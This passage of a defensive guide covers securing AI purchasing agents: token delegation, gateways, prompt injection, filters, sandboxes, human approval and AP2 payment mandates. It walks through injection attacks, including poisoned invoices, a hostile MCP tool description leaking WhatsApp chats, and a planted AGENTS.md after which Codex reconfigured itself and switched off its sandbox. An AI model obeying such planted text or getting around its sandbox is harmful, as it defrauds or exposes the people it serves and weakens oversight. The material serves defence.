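If the contracts server uses its own token in accounting because of the ban on forwarding, the accounting service can identify only the contracts server, not Lindt. This problem is more serious in longer chains.

Suppose Lindt may place orders of up to €5,000 and the purchasing agent up to €2,000. The purchasing agent delegates an order to a logistics agent, which may spend up to €20,000 on its own account. Because the logistics agent is acting for Lindt through the purchasing agent, the lowest of the three limits, €2,000, should apply. But if the contracts server receives only the logistics agent's identity, it will accept an order of up to €20,000.

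This can happen without an attack. Each agent is within its own limit, and Zheng and Zhang found that A2A has no rule to stop an agent from passing on more permissions than it received. The agencies recommend forbidding agents to change their own privileges, and allowing delegation only with an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

OAuth's token exchange standard covers part of this. A service sends the token it received to the authorization server and asks for a new one to use with the next service. The new token can name both the user and the agent or service acting for them. It can also list earlier links in the chain, but under the standard, services should not base access decisions on them. The €2,000 limit would therefore have to be in the new token or in a rule that the authorization server applies before issuing it.

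MCP's July 2026 text lists the OAuth standards it builds on, and token exchange isn't among them. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), developers had an open request in May for explicit support for it, because companies were improvising this step. Two MCP products may therefore pass on a user's identity in incompatible ways, or not at all.

Ordinary scopes are also too coarse for many of the manufacturer's rules. `payments:issue` can't express "up to €2,000, to suppliers with a matching order, until Friday". Another OAuth extension can carry amounts and other details, but MCP's list doesn't include it either. The NSA adds that MCP has no way for the parties to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, such as the permissions Lindt has as a buyer rather than a finance director. The manufacturer has to enforce such rules in its own servers or in a gateway.

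It is harder to establish whether the person still wants the action. Lindt may consent once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls that Lindt didn't foresee. Dissanayaka argues that OAuth can show that a grant is valid but not that the agent should have used it. No token format will show that, so some actions need fresh approval from a person.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The center proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards such as OAuth, and asks how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf. The paper is a proposal for public comment and sets no requirements for deployers yet.

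Until the standards improve, the manufacturer can keep its delegation chains short. If the purchasing agent places every order itself, the contracts server has to check only Lindt and one agent.

### Checks at each server or at a gateway

Each MCP server has to check tokens itself. The manufacturer therefore has three sets of rules but controls only one, because outside companies run the mail and payments servers. A gateway gives the manufacturer one place to block an agent from using a tool, whichever server offers it. The gateway can also apply rules that no single server could, such as refusing a payment to a supplier whose contract the agent has just amended.

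The agencies recommend a central decision point that verifies identity and permission for every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent checks permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over its scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on the old decisions. The attacker reaches account-management functions and then moves on to the agents for billing and refunds. Checking each request would have given the company a chance to stop the attacker.

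The agencies also warn against single points of failure, and a gateway can be one. Suppose the gateway and each server are available 99.9% of the time and fail independently:

| Work | Expected downtime a year without a gateway | With a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| A price lookup that needs one server | 8.8 hours | 17.5 hours |
| An order that needs all three servers | 26 hours | 35 hours |

About nine extra hours of downtime is tolerable for an agent that handles ten orders a day, since buyers can place urgent orders themselves. It would matter more to a company with hundreds of agents behind one gateway, because they would all stop at once. Running several copies of the gateway helps when a machine breaks, but not when a faulty rule is installed on every copy.

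When the gateway fails, the manufacturer can let the agent connect to the servers directly or make it stop. A direct connection lets orders continue but skips the gateway's checks, possibly during an attack that caused the failure. The agencies recommend that the agent stop by default and refer the matter to a person. The manufacturer might reasonably make an exception for price lookups, but not for payments.

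A gateway also attracts attackers if it stores the tokens for every server. If it makes all its calls under one shared identity, the servers' logs won't show which agent or person was responsible for each call.

Shared identities can also undermine consent. *Security Best Practices* describes an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service through a single client ID. After a user approves one client, the service may recognise the ID and skip its consent page for the next client, which could belong to an attacker. The MCP server must therefore ask the user to approve each client separately. A manufacturer whose gateway shares one ID among clients should check that it asks for these separate approvals.

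The safest arrangement is to check permissions at both the gateway and the server. The manufacturer's gateway can refuse every call to the tool that changes a supplier's bank details, and the purchasing agent's token can omit permission to use that tool. If someone deletes the gateway's rule by mistake, the payments server will still refuse the call.

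## Limiting the harm when an agent reads hostile content

Suppose a dishonest supplier adds a line to an invoice telling the purchasing agent to pay an older invoice again. The model treats the line as an instruction and requests the payment. The client attaches a valid token, and the payments server confirms that the token is current, names this server and permits payments. Every login check works, but the payment still goes through because the token shows only which agent is calling and for whom, not who wanted the payment.

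The model can't reliably tell either, because it receives everything as one stream of text, including the vendor's standing instructions, the buyer's request, the tool descriptions and the invoice. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give a tool's output less authority than a user's request. But the labels are text too, and training only creates a tendency, which is less reliable than a rule enforced by software. An older attack called SQL injection exploited a similar weakness in databases, where words typed into a web form could run as commands. Databases can now receive commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent way to do this.

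### Where hostile text comes from

| Route | Example at the manufacturer | Who can write the text |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | An invoice or a contract | Any supplier |
| Tool descriptions | The payment company's explanation of its payment tool | The server's operator, or anyone who takes over the server |
| Tool outputs | A note in a supplier's record | The operator, and anyone whose words the service stores |
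| Messages from remote agents | A quote from Harlow's agent | Harlow, and anyone who can manipulate its agent |

Hostile text in a tool's description or output is known as tool poisoning. The host puts tool descriptions into the context before the agent calls anything, so a poisoned description can affect tasks that never use the tool. Text in documents and tool outputs enters the context only when the agent fetches it, but far more people can write it.

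A server can deliver hostile text even if it has not been compromised. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how researchers at Tenet Security filed a fake bug report with Sentry, a service that collects software errors. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent ran the researchers' code with the developer's privileges, even when instructed to ignore such text. Firewalls and the security software on the computer did not detect the attack.

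A remote agent can pass on hostile text even if it isn't designed to deceive. For example, Harlow's agent could repeat text from a hostile email sent to Harlow. A2A doesn't show the manufacturer what that agent has read, so the manufacturer has to treat a quote from a trusted supplier much like a document from a stranger.

### One hostile server, one sound server

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a hostile server can change the way an agent uses a legitimate one. The researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a hostile server with a tool that offered a fact of the day. After the user approved this harmless tool, the hostile server changed the tool's description. The new description altered how the agent used the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages, and the agent sent the user's chat history to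 the attacker's number.

The agent never called the hostile tool, and the two servers never communicated. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the messages, because the agent had legitimate access to them and sent them through WhatsApp itself.

In another experiment, the researchers sent the user an ordinary WhatsApp message instead of using a hostile server. The agent read the message when it listed recent chats, then leaked the user's contacts. The text from the earlier experiment failed here until the researchers adapted it. They suspect that models give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions. They reported no success rate for either experiment, so the results show that the attacks were possible in April 2025, but not how often they worked.

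Keeping the two servers on separate agents or blocking the hostile server's changed description would have stopped that server's attack, but not the one delivered in a plain message. Allowing the agent to message only numbers in the user's contacts would have helped in both experiments, unless the attacker was already a contact.

### The 78.3% figure

When an agent is connected to five MCP servers, attacks succeed 78.3% of the time, according to a widely repeated figure. The figure comes from *Breaking the Protocol* by Maloyan and Namiot (2026), who adapted existing security tests to MCP and ran 847 attack scenarios. Dhamsania wrongly attributes it to Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks.

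In the study's multi-server test, an attacker already controlled one of the servers, so the results don't describe an agent whose servers are all sound. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the compromised server was the only one, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five servers, 72.4% of attacks also affected the work of other servers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all several generations old, and some of the study's attacks relied on sampling, a feature that MCP has since deprecated.

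The upward trend is more useful than the 78.3% figure, which is not a reliable estimate of the risk for an agent bought today. The trend makes sense because each new server adds tools that an attacker can misuse through hostile text.

### The file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also read instruction files, which pose a different problem because the agent is supposed to obey them. Programmers put a file called `AGENTS.md` in a project folder to explain how the project works, and the agent reads it when it starts. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by Forever Security on 22 October 2026, reported a hostile `AGENTS.md` on a customer's computer. Forever Security's software had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package, and its researchers traced the instruction to install it to an `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file had got there,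 though a website can save a file to that folder without a click.

The researchers then ran the attacker's own file against OpenAI's Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and tested Claude Code with a similar file. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, gives the firm's rates:

| Agent | What it did | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Followed the file and added an MCP server to its own settings, which installed the malicious package | More than 90% |
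| Claude Code | Changed a setting so that its requests and login token went to the researchers' server | About half |
| Claude Code | Ran the researchers' code in the same session | About a fifth |

Codex's new MCP server would have loaded in every later session, whatever the project. When the sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, blocked the download, Codex started another process with the sandbox switched off. Claude Code normally needs approval for the change to its settings, and it often refused to make the change.

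Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, so it has an interest in alarming readers. Its estimate of exposure is also unclear. It writes in one passage that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but in another that half of the companies it measured had employees using these assistants at all. The attack is better documented, since it began with a file on a real machine.

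The firm says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents worked as designed. That is debatable, since a maker could have its agent ignore instruction files in folders that browsers write to. For now, users have to protect themselves. Cornelißen advises starting agents only in a known project folder, or in an empty one for a quick job, and keeping approvals and the sandbox on. Anyone who finds an unfamiliar instruction file should check the agent's settings for unknown MCP servers and addresses, and replace the agent's credentials if any appear there. A company can also manage those settings centrally so that an agent can't add a server that isn't in the registry.

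### How often models fall for injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round of a recurring public competition that the security company Gray Swan runs with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. In that round, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered using ordinary tools, coding, and operating a computer through its screen. In one, a marketing email contained instructions meant to make an assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

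All 13 models failed at least sometimes, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. The participants knew the conversation so far and exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know this, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. However, attacks had to be concealed to count as successes, which lowers the rates by excluding attacks that did harm but left a trace in the answer.

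Later tests cover newer models and other kinds of work. *INFUSE* (2026) ran injections against agents from several model families and used a language model to judge whether each run was compromised. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in invented technical documents that a model had to turn into compliance records. Developers have also published their own results. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a browser test and a benchmark from Gray Swan. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI published a figure for that model in October.

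| Test | Model | What the rate counts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest rate) | Single attempts | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest rate) | Single attempts | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% |
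| OpenAI's test | GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections | 2.87% |
| *INFUSE* | Average of all models tested | Attack runs | 19.6% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Claude Sonnet 5 | Average over attack types | 10.7% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | GPT-4o | Average over attack types | 55.8% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Three small open models | Average over attack types | 83.8% to 89.7% |

These rates can't be ranked because each row uses a different definition of success. Even Gray Swan's results are hard to compare over time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition up to August 2026, and the organisers planned new scenarios for each.

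Averages also hide weak spots. Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions or extract data succeeded 0% and 2% of the time, so other attack types must account for most of its 10.7% average. An agent vendor that switches to a small open model to save money may raise the risk many times over, even if its tools stay the same. The manufacturer should ask its vendor for the attack success rate on the kind of tools the purchasing agent uses, how many attempts the attackers had, and whether any safeguards were on.

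### What gets past a 99% filter

A filter is a program, often another language model, that scans text before the agent reads it and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Suppose one stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that all 100 of 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. So there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

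After 10 attempts the chance is about 10%, and after 300 it is 95%. Sending 300 emails costs an attacker almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent. If an attacker sends the same text 100 times to a filter that always treats it the same way, either every copy passes or none does, so the chance of a breach stays at 1%. Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show some of this effect. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through the screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, success by the 200th would have been practically certain, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

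Attackers can also push the chance above 63% by adjusting attacks that fail or reusing ones that worked elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several model families. Companies that buy a popular filter also all share its blind spots.

Dependence between attempts doesn't change the average, though. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, one in 100 succeeds on average, whether the successes are spread evenly or come all at once.

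Hostile text that passes the filter does harm only if the agent follows it. If the filter misses 1% of hostile text and the agent follows 2% of what gets through, each attempt has a 0.02% chance of succeeding, and 100 independent attempts have about a 2% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably higher, because the filter and the agent are both language models, and wording that deceives one may well deceive the other. A stricter filter would help but would also block more genuine messages from suppliers.

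Safeguards can still greatly reduce successful attacks on a vulnerable model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, reports that they cut successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 from 80.41% to 7.43% in browser tests. They helped less on the computer-screen test, where they lowered the success rate at the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%.

### Limits that work outside the model

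The manufacturer has already moved its mail-reading tools to a separate agent. Maloyan and Namiot measured what this kind of separation costs when one server is hostile:

| When data would pass between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The host allows it | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The host asks the user | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| The host forbids it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding agents to move data between services stopped most attacks but also blocked about a third of the work they could otherwise do. The figures would differ for current models, but the trade-off remains because many useful tasks consist of moving data this way. Dividing agents by the sensitivity of their data blocks less work if a few checked fields can still pass between groups, as they do from the manufacturer's mail reader, but it can't protect the data within each group.

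Separation also guards against accidents. *MCPHunt* (2026) planted marked data on MCP servers and found that agents carried it to other servers with no attacker involved.

Sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and network connections, suits local servers and coding agents. But it can't limit what an agent does through tools it is allowed to call, which is why Invariant Labs says that sandboxing the hostile server would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack. A sandbox also offers little protection if the agent can switch it off, as Codex did. The operating system or a separate virtual machine should enforce the sandbox, with settings that the agent has no permission to change.

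Limits on outgoing traffic let an agent reach only approved addresses. They would have kept Claude Code's token from an attacker's server. They might not have stopped the malicious package, because it was on npm, a widely used public code library that a company would probably approve. They would not have stopped the WhatsApp leak, which travelled through an approved service. The purchasing agent could similarly leak data through its messages to suppliers' agents and through payment references.

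Parameter checks can narrow those exits. Before a call runs, ordinary software examines the inputs that the model filled in. For the payment tool, the manufacturer might require that:

- the supplier is in the company's register, and the bank account matches the one held there
- the invoice matches an open order and nobody has paid it
- the amount is within 2% of the order
- the payment reference contains only the invoice number

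These rules would have blocked the repeat payment at the start of this section, however persuasive the invoice was. They can't catch a wrong value that looks valid. If hostile text persuades the agent to order 5,000 bearings instead of 500 from a real supplier, the order may pass every check. Free text, such as the body of an email, is even harder to check with rules.

Security guidance often recommends that deployers treat every tool output as untrusted. Putting this rule in the model's instructions is easy but helps only somewhat. In a test by the security vendor Reco, a customer record contained an instruction to look up another company's deals. Anthropic's Fable model ran the search, even though it had been told to treat such fields as passive data and never follow instructions in them. Maloyan and Namiot told their models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation,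 and attacks across servers fell only from 61.3% to 47.2%. *MCPHunt* also found that generic reminders did little. Its most effective prompt, however, cut forbidden transfers by 98%, to 0.3%, though the effect varied between models.

Software outside the model can apply the same principle more firmly. The host could record that the purchasing agent has read supplier text during a task, then refuse any payment in that task until someone approves it. *MCPHunt* tested this kind of data-tracking guard with a single model. Less data crossed between servers, and the agent completed its tasks about as often as without it. The manufacturer may find such a guard more disruptive, because almost every order involves supplier text.

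### Do better models make these limits unnecessary?

Models have quickly become better at resisting hostile content. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 80.41% of the time in browser tests. In the same tests, Anthropic's later Mythos Preview failed in one scenario out of 148. OpenAI trained an automated attacker by having it compete against the models it was meant to help harden, and says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. Meanwhile, limits imposed outside the model keep agents from doing some useful work every day. For an agent that only looks up prices, a company could reasonably rely on a well-trained model and a simple filter.

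The best scores are less reassuring when money is at stake. With no failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the rule of thumb the manufacturer used for its 400 orders. That estimate assumes that attackers use the same kinds of attack as the testers, but attackers have good reason to look for others.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's auto mode. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample. His web page led the agent to run his code through its own sensible steps toward a summary, without containing any harmful instruction. Training a model to ignore hostile instructions does little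 against such an attack, but a sandbox without passwords or access to company systems would still limit the damage.

Researchers continue to attack recent models successfully too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that its strongest automated attackers could beat even the most robust models it tested. The tests switched off Gemini's defences outside the model, so the result doesn't apply directly to the product Google sells. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Gemini 4 Carbon, during long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

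The developers don't recommend relying on the model alone. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved. As paraphrased by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation does limited harm.

That is the stronger position for any agent that can spend money or disclose secrets. A better model makes successful attacks rarer, but the limits on the agent determine how much harm one can do. If the purchasing agent can pay only registered accounts for open orders, an injection that gets through might make the manufacturer pay a real supplier too early. Without those limits, it could send the money to a stranger.

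## Requiring human approval for payments and other consequential actions

Checks on the payment tool can stop the purchasing agent from paying strangers, but they won't catch an order for 5,000 bearings that should have been 500. A human buyer who reviewed the order would probably notice the mistake. Nobody has time to review everything the agent does, so the manufacturer has to choose which actions need a person's approval.

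### Which actions should wait

Using impact, likelihood of error and reversibility, the manufacturer might sort the agent's actions like this:

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Can staff undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a price | Low | Moderate | Nothing to undo | No approval |
| Ask a supplier's agent for a quote | Low | Low, with fixed fields | No, the supplier has read it | No approval |
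| Order at the contract price | Medium | Moderate | Yes, until the goods ship | Approval above €2,000 |
| Send a supplier free text | Varies | Moderate | No | Approval, unless it uses a standard template |
| Pay a known account for a matching order | High | Low, after software checks | Only if the supplier returns the money | Approval at first |
| Pay a new account | High | Higher | Perhaps never | Always approval |

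Actions are often easy to reverse only for a limited time. An order for bearings is easy to cancel on Monday but expensive by Wednesday, when the lorry has left. If a buyer reviews orders only on Fridays, most of them are effectively irreversible by the time they are reviewed.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records among the actions that need a human checkpoint. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. A second agent that reads the same hostile invoice may be misled by the same text, so the manufacturer should give that agent only the order and the payment details.

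The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. An agent that misjudges a payment may also misjudge whether the payment needs checking. A dishonest supplier could also mislead the agent by writing on an invoice that the finance department has already approved it. The approval rule therefore belongs in software that the model cannot change, such as the gateway or the payments server. The agent may ask for approval more often than the rule requires, but never less often.

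### How an MCP server asks a question during a call

The manufacturer can build the €2,000 rule into its contracts server, because MCP lets a server ask the user for information before it finishes a call. The protocol's name for this is elicitation. Suppose Lindt, the buyer, asks for 500 bearings at €4.10 each, which comes to €2,050:

1. The client calls the tool that creates orders.
2. The server sees that the total is over the limit. It returns a question instead of creating the order.
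3. The host shows the question to Lindt, who can accept it, decline it or close the window.
4. The client repeats the original call under a new `id`, with Lindt's answer attached.
5. The server checks the answer and creates the order.

The server's reply in step 2 might look like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_order": {
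        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Order 500 of B-204 from Harlow Bearings for EUR 2,050.00?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "[protected text]"
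  }
}
```

Before July 2026, the server sent its question as a separate request while the original call stayed open. Like the old sessions, this tied the client to one copy of the server. Supabase, a database company, wanted its tools to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. Its head of product said in the Model Context Protocol release announcement that the old method had made this difficult.

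The Model Context Protocol release candidate also allows servers to send questions only while they are handling a client's request. Earlier versions recommended this but did not require it. Every question now follows from something the user or the agent started.

The server no longer has to keep the call's state itself, so it can put that state in the `requestState` field, which the client is supposed to return unchanged. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, shows that if the server accepts the returned state without checking it, a malicious client could alter it to indicate that the user has already confirmed the action, and could also change the action's target. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to detect tampering whenever the state affects permissions or business decisions. It also recommends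 tying the state to one user, one request and a short expiry time.

Even with those measures, someone could submit Lindt's approval twice before it expires and get 1,000 bearings. To prevent this, the contracts server has to record that it has used the approval. The manufacturer can test this by sending the same approved call again.

Some clients can't show questions, and a server must not send one to a client that has not declared support for them. Körbächer advises that the server cleanly refuse destructive actions in that case. The manufacturer should connect such a client in a test environment and confirm that the €2,050 order fails.

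### Why "accept" does not prove informed consent

An `accept` response is only the client's report to the contracts server. It doesn't prove that Lindt read the question, or even saw it. Under the Model Context Protocol, the client gathers answers "from the user or other sources", so a host could fill in the form itself, and the server couldn't distinguish that from a click by Lindt.

Forms can also make approval too easy. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) allows default values and recommends that clients pre-fill fields with them, so an approval box could appear with "yes" already selected. The manufacturer should leave approval fields empty and treat a closed window as a refusal.

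A server may also send the user to a web page instead of showing a form. It must do this for passwords, access tokens and payment credentials, which would otherwise pass through the client. With a web page, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open it. The user might then leave without approving anything, and the client isn't directly told the outcome. So the payments server has to check its own records for the user's approval before it pays.

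Neither method is designed to get a second person's approval. Both send the question to the person using the client. For web pages, the server must verify the identity of whoever opens the link, because otherwise an attacker could send the link to a colleague and gain access to the colleague's account. Lindt's own approval can catch the agent's mistakes but not fraud by Lindt. If finance staff have to release a payment that Lindt requested, the payments server should hold it as pending and request their approval through a separate system.

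The server writes the question the user sees, so a malicious server could describe one action and carry out another. Clients must show which server sent the question, which at least lets Lindt notice when a question about payments comes from the mail server.

### What the approver needs to see

"The agent wants to use the payment tool. Allow?" gives a person nothing to check. A useful request for paying the bearings invoice would contain:

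| What to show | Example | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay invoice 7731 today by bank transfer | The tool call that will run |
| Recipient | Harlow Bearings, account ending 4821, last paid in October | The company's supplier register |
| Amount | €2,050.00, the same as order 5120 | The tool call and the order |
| Source of the request | Lindt requested the order, and the invoice came by email | The host's records |
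| How to undo it | Cancel before 16:00, after which Harlow must return the money | The payment company's terms |

Ordinary software should fill in these fields. If the agent writes the summary, a malicious invoice may have influenced its wording, and the approver could be checking the payment against the attacker's description. The agent can add an explanation, but the screen should label it as the agent's and show it separately from the fields.

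The source of the details in an approval request is easy to leave out, but it is often the most useful item. A request to pay a new account looks ordinary until the approver sees that the account number came from an email rather than the supplier's contract. The approver can then phone the supplier on a number from the company's own records.

Approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the agent then changes the amount or the account, the software has to request approval again. Standing permissions extend approval to actions the user hasn't seen. OX Security found, for example, that a user's "always allow" for a harmless file also covered a sensitive one.

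### A thousand approvals or thirty

Suppose each order involves five changes: a request for a quote, the order itself, two messages to the supplier and a payment. With 200 orders a month, the manufacturer could choose among these rules:

| Rule | Approvals a month | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | 1,000 | About 33 hours |
| Approve every payment | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
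| Approve new payees and large sums (15% of orders, one approval each) | 30 | 1 hour |

Approving every change takes nearly a week of somebody's working time and may also work badly. If two of the 1,000 requests contain a serious error, the approver sees 499 sound requests for each bad one and has good reason to stop reading them. A server can worsen this approval fatigue because MCP allows it to repeat a question until it gets the information it requested, and Körbächer points out that nothing in the protocol ends the loop.

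The joint guidance recommends human approval but doesn't give figures on how often people approve bad requests. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, asking the user before data moved between servers roughly halved successful attacks. That is a real improvement but far from complete protection, and the experiment doesn't show how a trained buyer would handle purchase orders.

The manufacturer can test how often its approvers miss wrong requests. It could mix 20 deliberately wrong ones into the queue, in a form that can't trigger a real order, and count how many the buyer approves. If the buyer approves six, the estimated miss rate is 30%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

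Asking a buyer to approve fewer requests does not necessarily catch more errors. Suppose a buyer who sees every request catches 40% of errors, while one who sees only 30 requests catches 90% of the errors among them. The narrower rule catches more errors overall only if those 30 requests contain more than about 44% of all errors (0.40 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.44). They may well contain that share of the money at risk, since the rule selects large sums, but they are less likely to contain that share of the mistakes.

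The narrower rule lets through:

- the wrong part or quantity in a small order
- a large purchase that the agent has split into several small ones
- a second payment of a small invoice, if the check for duplicates fails
- a payment to a known supplier's changed bank account, if the software recognises payees by name
- confidential details in a message to a supplier.

If "large" means more than €2,000, the 170 orders that nobody reviews could add up to €340,000 a month. A total limit of €20,000 a week on these orders would reduce that to about €87,000 a month and make it less useful to split a large order into smaller ones. The software should also treat any new account number as a new payee. A buyer could check a random 17 of the 170 orders afterwards. This would take another 34 minutes and may reveal small, recurring errors.

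Having a person approve every payment is the better starting point for the purchasing agent. It takes less than seven hours a month, covers the action that is hardest to reverse, and fits the manufacturer's plan to expand the agent's autonomy in stages. The manufacturer can move to the narrower rule once it has its own error counts. The agent can send quotes and routine messages without approval from the beginning, as long as software limits what they contain.

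### How AP2 records what a user authorised

An approval inside the manufacturer's own systems means little to Harlow or a bank, because neither can see who gave it. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards, writes that payment systems assume a person is present at checkout. They offer little support for delegating authority to software or for proving what a user intended.

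The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to supply that proof. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and version 0.2, released on 28 April 2026, added payments with no person present. The shopping and merchant agents can negotiate over A2A while AP2 handles authorisation.

AP2's basic document is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they work together when the user is present. If Lindt were buying bearings from Harlow's online shop, the steps would be:

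1. Harlow signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The purchasing agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model.
3. The trusted surface shows Lindt the contents and, after Lindt approves, creates the signed mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
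5. The agent sends Harlow the token and the checkout mandate. Harlow checks that the mandate matches the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks the payment.
6. Harlow and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a fingerprint of Harlow's checkout, a short code computed from its contents. If the agent changes the quantity after Lindt approves, the fingerprint no longer matches and Harlow must reject the purchase.

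Lindt may sign the mandate with a personal digital credential, or the company that provides the agent may sign it with its own key after obtaining Lindt's consent on screen. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* warns that the provider must keep the agent away from this key. A merchant that accepts a mandate signed by the provider is trusting the provider that a person approved it, so the manufacturer should find out which arrangement its vendor uses.

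### Spending limits when nobody is present

For a later purchase, the user signs an open mandate, which sets conditions instead of approving one finished checkout. Before the user signs, the agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants. Once the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and presents both mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks the offer against the user's conditions and can bring the user back into the process if it is unsure.

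Open mandates can express rules that an ordinary OAuth scope cannot. Lindt could allow payments of up to €2,000 each, only to Harlow, until Friday, with a total budget of €5,000. Without the budget, an agent allowed to pay repeatedly could make ten payments of €2,000 without exceeding the per-payment limit. Enforcing the budget requires someone to keep a running total of the payments.

Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to use one open mandate for several overlapping purchases. Payment companies may reject such purchases but don't have to. The manufacturer should ask its credential provider whether it keeps the running total and blocks duplicates, because a manipulated agent can't be relied on to do so.

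The units need checking as well. AP2's documentation defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars, and the budget example also appears to be in whole dollars. If the manufacturer's software writes a €2,000 limit as 2,000 and the checker reads cents, the agent can spend only €20. If the software writes the limit as 200,000 and the checker reads euros, the agent could spend €200,000. A test payment of €1,999 would expose the first mistake, and one of €2,001 would expose the second.

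### What a signed mandate can settle in a dispute

Suppose Harlow delivers 5,000 bearings and the manufacturer insists it ordered 500. An adjudicator, such as a card network, can compare the signed checkout, the two mandates and the receipts. If the checkout mandate specifies 500, Harlow delivered the wrong quantity. If it specifies 5,000, the manufacturer can't easily deny that somebody approved that number.

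This works only if the documents are kept. AP2 does not specify how long companies should keep them, how an adjudicator obtains them or how a dispute proceeds. The manufacturer should store the mandates in their original signed form, because nobody can recompute the fingerprints from a printed summary. Who pays for a mistaken purchase is a separate legal question.

A valid mandate does not show that the agent understood the request. If Lindt asks for "the same bearings as last time" and the agent picks part B-240 instead of B-204, the approval screen will show B-240. Lindt may approve it without noticing, and every signature will be valid. AP2 bases authorization on what a person has seen rather than on the model's interpretation, but this helps only to the extent that the person reads the screen. AP2 therefore depends on good approval screens as much as MCP does.

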